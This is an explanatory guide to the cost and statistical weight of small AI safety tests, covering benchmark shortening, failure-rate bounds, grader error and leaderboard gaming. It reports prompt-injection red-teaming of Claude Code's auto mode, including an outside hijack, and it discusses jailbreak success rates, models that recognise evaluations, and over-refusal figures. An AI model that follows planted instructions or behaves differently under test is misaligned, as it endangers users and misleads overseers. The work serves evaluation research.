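| | At Opus 4.1 prices | At Gemini 2.0 Flash prices |
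|---|---|---|
| Answers | $15.60 | $0.08 |
| Grading | $9.60 | $0.06 |
| One run | $25.20 | $0.14 |
| Five runs | $126.00 | $0.72 |

Models that reason before answering cost more, because the tester pays for the reasoning too. Inspect Evals advises contributors to assume that Gemini's reasoning models use about ten times as many tokens as others. With ten times the output, one run at the higher prices would cost about $160.

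A real bill suggests these figures are about right. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks with a total of 12,708 questions. They paid about $100 for roughly 370,000 answers, and the work took a day. At that rate, 400 answers would cost 11 cents. A refusal test on the same models would have cost more, because multiple-choice answers are short and need no AI grader.

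Labour costs more than any of this. Reading 100 answers at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes. With another half a day to install the software, run the trial and sort out errors, the job fills a working day. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $370, nearly 15 times the computing bill for one run at the higher prices. A volunteer's labour is free, but the time it takes limits how many tests they will do.

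The half-day estimate may be optimistic. According to a funding appeal for Inspect Evals on Manifund, users, including eight staff at the British and American government institutes, reported having to do their own quality checks because some evaluations crashed and others failed silently, for example with badly configured tools. People asking for money to fix a problem have a reason to stress it. Still, beginners have at least as much reason as professional testers to check a ready-made test before trusting it.

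### Why agent tests cost more

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publicly compares AI agents on tasks such as coding, using websites and customer service. Hugging Face reports that HAL's organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average run therefore cost about $1.84, compared with about six cents to get and grade one answer to a refusal prompt at the higher prices above.

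Much of the difference comes from rereading. At every step, the harness typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the contents of files and web pages. If each step adds s tokens, a task with k steps makes the model read

s × k(k + 1) / 2

tokens in total. A 50-step task that adds 1,000 tokens per step comes to about 1.3 million tokens, or $19 at Opus 4.1's price. A task twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Many providers charge less for text the model has already read, which softens this a good deal.

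The cost also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software through which an agent uses its tools. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right. A tester who bases a budget on someone else's costs could easily be off by a factor of about ten.

Repeating tests multiplies these costs. HAL's organisers ran each combination once, and running each one eight times would have raised the bill to about $320,000. Repeats are necessary because agents' results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent can complete 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2%. So agents must complete some tasks almost every time and others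 only occasionally, and a single attempt can't show which are which.

HAL's benchmarks mostly measure capability, but at its average of $1.84 per task, an agent safety test such as AgentHarm, which has 176 tasks, would cost about $320 for one pass and $2,600 for eight. The true cost could be much lower if the tasks are short. A small organisation could afford this, but few individuals would pay it to check one claim about one model.

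Reading agent transcripts is also worth the time because a score can reflect faults in the test rather than the agent's behavior. An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. On two of HAL's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. A broken tool usually lowers the score in a capability test, but it can raise the score in a safety test, because an agent whose email tool has crashed can't send a fraudulent email. A tester who doesn't check for such faults could wrongly report that the model is safe.

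### Shortened benchmarks

Testers can often drop most of a benchmark's items, because many add very little information. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks estimated scores on a general knowledge test from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

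Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, explains why this works. In the version that Spagliardi and colleagues used, the chance that a model responds safely to an item is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the model's overall level of safety and b is the item's difficulty. When θ = b, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. For an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model at θ = 0 responds safely 12% of the time and a model at θ = 2 responds safely 88% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the item barely separates the two models.

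The information an item gives about θ depends on how fast P changes as θ changes, compared with the randomness of a single answer. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a yes-or-no result is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

information = a²P(1 − P).

For a given a, this is largest when P is 0.5. A tester who already knows that a model will pass an item learns nothing from watching it pass. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99, so a tester would need around 25 items that the model passes 99% of the time to learn as much about θ as from one item that it passes half the time.

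An adaptive test uses this formula to choose its items. It starts with a guess at θ, gives the model the most informative item for that guess, updates the guess from the answer and repeats. School and university entrance exams have worked this way for decades. Giving every model the same short list of informative items is simpler and makes the results easier to compare.

Agent benchmarks don't shrink nearly as well. The best method Hugging Face found keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The formula supports this range, since P(1 − P) is at least 0.21 throughout it, or 84% of the maximum. But each remaining task still needs a long, erratic run. Cutting HAL's $320,000 bill by a factor of 3.5 would still leave about $91,000.

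### Six safety benchmarks, cut down

Spagliardi and colleagues tested whether these methods work for safety. For each of six benchmarks, they set aside 10 models at random, used the rest to estimate a and b for every item, and then ranked the 10 on both a short version and the full one. They repeated this with 70 to 100 different random splits. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, and aimed for 0.90.

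| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation for as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Where the adaptive test reached the target, it saved at least 80% of the items, and 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024. But randomly picked items did slightly better on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, they reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

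Even on AIR-Bench, the method saves less than the 99.9% suggests, because 38 random items already gave a correlation of 0.93. At the higher prices in the cost example, 38 items cost about $2.40 and 6 items about 40 cents. Saving those two dollars first requires full results from dozens of other models to estimate a and b. The researchers could take theirs from HELM for four of the six benchmarks. They recommend the method for benchmarks that people will use repeatedly, but for a single test on a small benchmark they would run every item. At least on AIR-Bench, a user with a few dollars would do nearly as well with 50 random items and no statistical modeling.

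A correlation of 0.90 also allows many errors in the ranking. If first and second place swapped in a ranking of 10 models, and third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A user choosing between two closely matched models could easily pick the wrong one.

The greater danger is using a shortened benchmark to decide whether a model is safe. When choosing their fixed lists, the researchers discarded items that practically every model handled the same way. That makes sense for ranking, since such items can't separate the models. But it also removes harmful requests that every model so far has refused, which are the ones where a new model's failure would be most alarming.

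Rare failures also slip through small samples of any kind. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 3 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts. A full run would include all three prompts, while 6 random items would include at least one of them about 0.3% of the time. Choosing the 6 for their information wouldn't help unless other models happened to disagree on the same prompts. (The margin of error on a small test is a subject of its own.)

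The researchers claim one advantage for safety testing in particular. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ estimates still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread is useful for ranking the safest models, but counting failures instead of successes also shows the difference. Two of the models scored 95.7% and 99.9%, which on 1,000 prompts means about 43 failures against 1.

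The method also assumes that safety is a single quantity. A model might resist direct harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and one value of θ can't describe both. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that scoring every answer as safe or unsafe ignores how bad the unsafe ones were. They tested only single questions and answers, and left agents for later work.

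### Cheaper models and longer tasks

Falling prices may help outside testers more than shorter benchmarks do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If HAL's costs fell that fast, the $320,000 comparison would cost about $25,000 a year later.

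But that estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and much of the fall in price comes from newer, cheaper models that match older, expensive ones. A tester can switch to a cheaper grader or a cheaper model to play the user, but can't switch the model under test, so checking a claim about a company's flagship model means paying the flagship's price.

Tasks are also getting longer. The cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of a task's length, so tasks only 3.6 times as long would cancel out a 13-fold fall in price (√13 ≈ 3.6). With large discounts for text already read, tasks would have to become closer to 13 times as long to cancel it out. HELM's original comparison in 2022 cost around $100,000 for 30 models and 42 test scenarios, or about $80 per model-scenario pair. HAL's comparison cost about $490 per pair. The two tested different things, but thorough testing was plainly still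 expensive even though models had become cheaper.

The answers in a refusal test already cost less than the tester's time to read them is worth, so further price falls would make little difference. AI could reduce the reading time too. Inspect's guide recommends an add-on that teaches coding agents to monitor runs, read logs and analyse results. This would save the tester most of a day, but if an agent also does the spot check on the grader, no person will have read the answers.

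## How much does a small test prove?

A few hundred answers can show that a model fails often, but they are far too few to show that it never fails. A tester can often estimate how much a result would prove before spending any money.

### Why a failure usually counts for more

Suppose that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 50% of the time. For a reader who starts at even odds, the probability that the model is safe after a pass is

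0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%,

and after a failure it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

An unsafe model passes half the time, so a pass is only 1.9 times as likely from a safe model, while a failure is ten times as likely from an unsafe one. It would take four passes on independent tests to outweigh one failure.

The imbalance comes from this test, and another test could reverse it. If safe models passed a hard test 80% of the time and unsafe models passed it 1% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of safety to 99%, while a failure would lower it only to 17%.

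Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that benchmark results, too, can be either strong or weak evidence. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts to find out whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or only 0.5%. A run with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a single harmful answer favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, either result is weak evidence. A run with no harmful answers favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

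A tester can learn more from a few good trials than from thousands of poor ones. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A model that survives this campaign has given as much evidence of safety as it would by passing about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1% case. But the tester has to know those two rates, which means first trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has also run only one trial.

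### What zero failures rule out

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

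| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean sheet if 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 (SimpleSafetyTests) | 3.0% | 90% |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 0.75% | 67% |
| 5,694 (AIR-Bench 2024) | 0.05% | 0.3% |

A clean run on HarmBench is therefore good evidence that the model fails on fewer than about one in 130 requests of that kind, but it is little help in judging whether the model fails on one in 1,000. Shortening a benchmark from 400 items to 20 may barely change how models rank, but it raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run from 0.75% to 13.9%.

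If a test does produce failures, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between the two ends. After zero failures its upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 0.92% for HarmBench, so testers should say which version they used. Nazeri and colleagues also sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one, so a limit calculated at one setting doesn't apply to another.

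Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is about 19%.

### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its programming agent. This mode uses an automated check to approve or block the agent's actions instead of requiring the user to approve each one. The evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, the firm that red-teamed Fable 5.1's safeguards. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten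 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario have a lot in common. If each scenario either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4.1%. The truth probably lies in between. The usual correction for such clusters is

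effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at one third, the 720 attempts are worth 180 and the limit is about 1.7%. This is only an approximation, as Kaur points out. Readers can't estimate ρ from these results either, because every run had the same outcome. And if the scenarios themselves resemble one another, even 72 is too generous.

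Ignoring clusters of related questions can badly understate the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

Whichever figure a reader uses, the limit covers only attacks like those Trajectory Labs sampled. Those attacks targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer models, as a determined attacker would. The automated check's results were quite different in other tests in the same announcement. It missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, even after Anthropic had strengthened it, and 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers.

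The 720 attempts are also weak evidence of how much auto mode helped. With the check off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without the check, and a fall from two successes to none could easily be chance.

Willison (2026), the programmer who wrote about Fable 5's hidden safeguards, responded that he would like to see more independent confirmation. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, later succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of runs, in sets of five. For three successes in five, the exact 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. That range is too wide to show how reliable the attack is, but even 15% is far above 4.1%. The two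 results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Rehberger says Anthropic told him that auto mode is not a security guarantee.

### Failures too rare to see

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million uses. At the prices in the earlier HarmBench example, that would cost about $190,000 for the expensive model and $1,100 for the cheap one. Such failures still matter, because a model that answers a million requests a day would fail this way once a day on average.

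Even developers struggle to detect very rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI tried on four releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in total. They take real conversations up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and look for misbehaviour. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

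Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations per model to predict rates of misbehaviour. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 using OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good for free data, though WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may suit other companies' models less well.

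Many tests miss rare failures because they ask each question only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but after 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of this increase could be grader error, since a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The grader can't have made errors that often on every model, though, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%.

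Angell and colleagues also offer a cheaper method, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer the weight

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the altered model).

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these counts over all answers, with safe answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Users can do this only with open-weight models, because they need access to the model's internals. Even with a 20-fold reduction, testing for a one-in-a-million failure would take 150,000 trials.

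Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce the bad behaviour, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. They made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Such forecasts depend on the pattern continuing beyond the data.

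### When the grader is wrong

The earlier example of a grader that turned a 2% failure rate into 5% follows a general rule. The rate a tester will see on average is

apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p),

where sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the grader catches and specificity is the share of safe answers it correctly leaves alone. With a true rate of 1%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97%, the apparent rate is 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. A perfect model would score 3%, and one that fails twice as often would score only 4.7%.

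Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978, which in this case is

p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction turns 3.9% back into 1% if the tester knows the grader's error rates. Testers have to estimate these from answers that people have labelled, and small mistakes in the estimates can change the corrected score a lot. If the specificity were really 98%, the same 3.9% would mean a true rate of 2.1%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a test of 400 answers, with error rates estimated from 100 harmful and 100 safe labelled answers, would give an interval from 0% to about 5%. Such a test would flag only about 15 answers, so reading them all is simpler.

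Asking the same AI grader to rate an item again helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Testers who compare models should also check the grader's accuracy on each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same correction for grader error on every model can create a false difference between them.

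Some answers are neither safe nor harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Shaik, Li and Luo ran 26 small models on five benchmark suites and analysed 715,312 graded answers. A harmful answer scored 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labelled 55% of the answers ambiguous and a large Llama model 47%. With GPT-4o's labels, a model's rank on HarmBench varied by 7.4 places on average, depending on how the researchers counted the ambiguous answers. On SimpleSafetyTests, where GPT-4o labelled only 6% ambiguous, ranks moved by less than one place.

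Ambiguous labels were more common when answers were less fluent or strayed from the question. Under this scoring, a model that wrote only gibberish could score 0.5, higher than a fluent model that refused 45% of harmful requests and obeyed the rest. Shaik and colleagues did not have anyone check the labels by hand. They also found much less ambiguity among larger models on AIR-Bench, but small open-weight models are the easiest for users to test at home.

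### Comparing attack success rates

Two attack success rates can differ even when the models are equally safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

In one published comparison, a jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers per request with the first method and selected the most promising, but only one with the rival. Over 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 160 requests, without using a jailbreak, from an older Llama model with its randomness set unusually high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak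 in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different grader.

The requests may also be less harmful than their label suggests. That earlier study reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in the category and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

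Grader errors can also differ between models. In a worked example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. But it misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. In a similar real case, graders in one study often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

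By these standards, Anthropic's comparison with a competitor is fairly sound. Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same browser software, and 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in the comparable mode. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since updated that mode. The result is good evidence about these attacks on those versions, but it doesn't establish which product is safer against an attacker who adapts.

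### Making a small test worth citing

Before the first run, a tester should write down the items, the grading rule, the treatment of ambiguous answers and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise it's easy to find a reason afterwards to exclude an inconvenient answer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for AI evaluation, gives a small example in which the rule allowed a false-positive rate of up to 20%. The test found no false positives among 20 components, so the upper limit on the rate was 13.9% and the protocol passed. According to the paper, this is no guarantee for kinds of component the test didn't cover.

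Williams and colleagues also fixed their hypotheses in advance. They predicted that their method would beat two simpler forecasts, but the results supported only one prediction. They published both outcomes, along with a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21. An outside tester who also fixed hypotheses in advance and published the failures would be easier to believe.

Repeating questions helps, but each repeat helps less than the last. In one of Miller's examples, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, so after a few it's better to add new questions. Rare failures are an exception, since some appear only after thousands of answers to the same question.

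Every rate needs an interval, and readers need the counts behind it. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, from which Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what users experience. In nine such developer documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. An amateur can easily report both, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates intervals for clustered items and estimates how many items a comparison needs. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons made, including any the tester doesn't report.

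Publishing every result matters most when many people run tests. Suppose 20 users independently run the test from the first example, which a safe model fails 5% of the time. Even if the model is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them sees a failure. If the only result posted is a failure, a reader who starts at even odds and knows that 19 other users also ran the test should still give the model a 39% chance of being safe, rather than 9%. If all 20 users post their results, and these are 19 passes and one failure, that record is about 20,000 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

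## Can developers or models game a public test?

Yes, and a score can also mislead when nobody meant to cheat. Test prompts end up in training data, and models sometimes recognise a test. Developers can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or serve a different model from the one they name. New prompts expose much of the memorising and score-picking, but they help less against a model that recognises tests and hardly at all against a swapped model. Secret prompts are harder to train on, but readers have to trust whoever keeps them.

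### Training on the test

A model has to memorise hundreds of answers to cheat on a maths benchmark, but on a refusal benchmark it only has to learn which prompts to refuse, because nearly every correct answer is a refusal. A developer could contaminate the training data deliberately, by adding the published prompts to its safety training, or accidentally, by training on papers and code repositories that reproduce them. Training on harmful prompts isn't cheating in itself, because developers also do it to make models safer. The score is misleading if the model has learned to refuse the published prompts but not others like them.

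Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by deliberately training a model on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model whose training data included three copies of six capability benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained only on clean data. In *CoEval* (2026), a tiny model that had memorised 200 public science questions outranked GPT-4o mini on those questions, but not on fresh ones.

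*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared safety scores on nine public tests with scores on newly written prompts. An AI model wrote the new prompts from records of real AI incidents, and two people checked a sample of 200. The researchers also wrote harmless requests that sounded risky, to see which models refused too much. The models tested are no longer the latest.

| Model | Safe on public tests | Safe on new prompts | Harmless requests answered |
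|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4 | 97.0% | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Contamination could explain the large falls, but so could the difficulty of the new prompts. The researchers chose difficult prompts that split a panel of models, which would lower scores even if no model had seen the public tests. Difficulty can't explain all the changes either, because Qwen3.5 rose by 13.5 points. Part of the explanation is that the public average mixes two kinds of test. Seven of the nine check whether a model refuses, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. The ranking on the public average had almost no correlation with the ranking on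 the new prompts (−0.016), but the correlation rose to 0.670 when the average included only the seven refusal tests.

The last column of the table suggests another cause. The models whose scores fell furthest answered almost every harmless request, while Claude 3.5, whose score didn't fall, refused about a third. A model inclined to answer will struggle with borderline prompts whether or not it has memorised the public ones, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone trained on the tests. Claude 4.5 did well on both harmless and borderline requests, so developers can avoid the trade-off to some extent. Whatever the cause, a public score of 97% can be a poor guide to how a model handles new requests.

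Tests of the filters around models leave the same uncertainty. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten safety filters on public and new prompts. One filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another's fell by only 6.5 points. But Young used only 145 new prompts, and many were framed as business or research requests, so they differed from the public ones in style as well as age. *SDEval* (2025) reports that altering public safety items lowered the scores of models that handle images and suggests leakage as a cause, but the altered items may also have been harder.

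Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, offer a way to separate memorising from difficulty. They take a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on paraphrases, and then subtract the same gap for a clean model:

contamination = (original − paraphrase)_tested − (original − paraphrase)_clean.

On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording had made the questions harder. Without the correction, nearly every model would have looked contaminated. Models deliberately trained on leaked test questions showed an average effect of 18.7 points after the correction, and two control models showed −1.2.

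The method misses models that trained on the paraphrases instead of the originals, but entirely new questions caught them. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a trial of twenty ways to update a benchmark. None of those that preserved the meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination on every benchmark. A tester who wants to rule out memorising should therefore write new prompts, not just reword old ones.

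Xiao and Cheng also found that contamination rarely changed the order of models. Across 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone relying on a claim like "refuses 94% of harmful requests", because every score could be five points too high without changing the ranking. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, so the results could be different for newer models or safety tests.

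An ordinary user can run this kind of check, but a small one is imprecise. If a model scores 97% on 400 public prompts and 90% on 100 new ones, the seven-point drop has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The user also has to run both sets on several other models to find out whether the new prompts are harder, and that comparison adds noise.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

A developer can get a flattering score without training on the test, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer, not by safety. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for one of two answers from unnamed models, and the site converts the votes into scores.

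*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

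Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, with a true score μ, and that each measured score is off by random noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that one version scores below μ + xσ is Φ(x), the normal distribution function, so the chance that all 27 do is Φ(x)²⁷. The average of the highest score follows from this:

expected best of n = μ + c_n σ, where c_n = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

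and φ is the normal density. For two versions c_n is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, for 27 it is 2.00 and for 50 it is 2.25. Publishing the best of 27 equal versions therefore adds two standard deviations of pure luck to the score.

The size of that gain in points depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins were roughly ±21 points, so σ was about 11, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 22 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5 and a gain of roughly 10 points for 27 versions.

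*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports much larger figures from simulations, but they conflict. In one place ten versions add about 100 points, and in another 20 versions add about 50. By the formula, these would need spreads of 65 and 27 points, far more than the noise in the experiment with identical copies. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, which seems right. Versions could differ that much in real quality, but then picking the best one is a sensible way to choose a product. Singh and colleagues did find a 38-point gap between two different versions of another Cohere model.

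LMArena also points out that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model keeps its first 3,000 votes and collects 3,000 more, a lucky gain of 11 points shrinks to about 5.5. The site promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label doesn't reveal the hidden scores. LMArena says that any company may test many versions if capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues want it to ban retractions and cap the number of versions a company can test at once. Willison, commenting on an earlier reply from the site, was disappointed that it didn't address the hidden scores, which would help people judge how well a company builds models.

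A fixed safety benchmark gets no new votes to correct a lucky score. If a company ran 27 versions of a model on HarmBench's 400 prompts and each truly handled 95% of such requests safely, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 1.1 points and the best version would score about 97%. Its failure rate would appear to be about 3% instead of 5%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. An outsider who reran the released version on the same 400 prompts would remove only part of the luck, since that version may happen to suit those prompts. Testing it on new prompts of the same kind would remove all of it.

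A second advantage of private testing is that the company sees what people ask. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. In an experiment, training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI grader, so the gain on the live site is unknown. Even so, a developer can apparently train towards a test without copying any of its items.

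### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness could undermine a test even if the developer is honest and the prompts are new. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open-weight models that examined how common evaluation awareness is and whether it changes behaviour.

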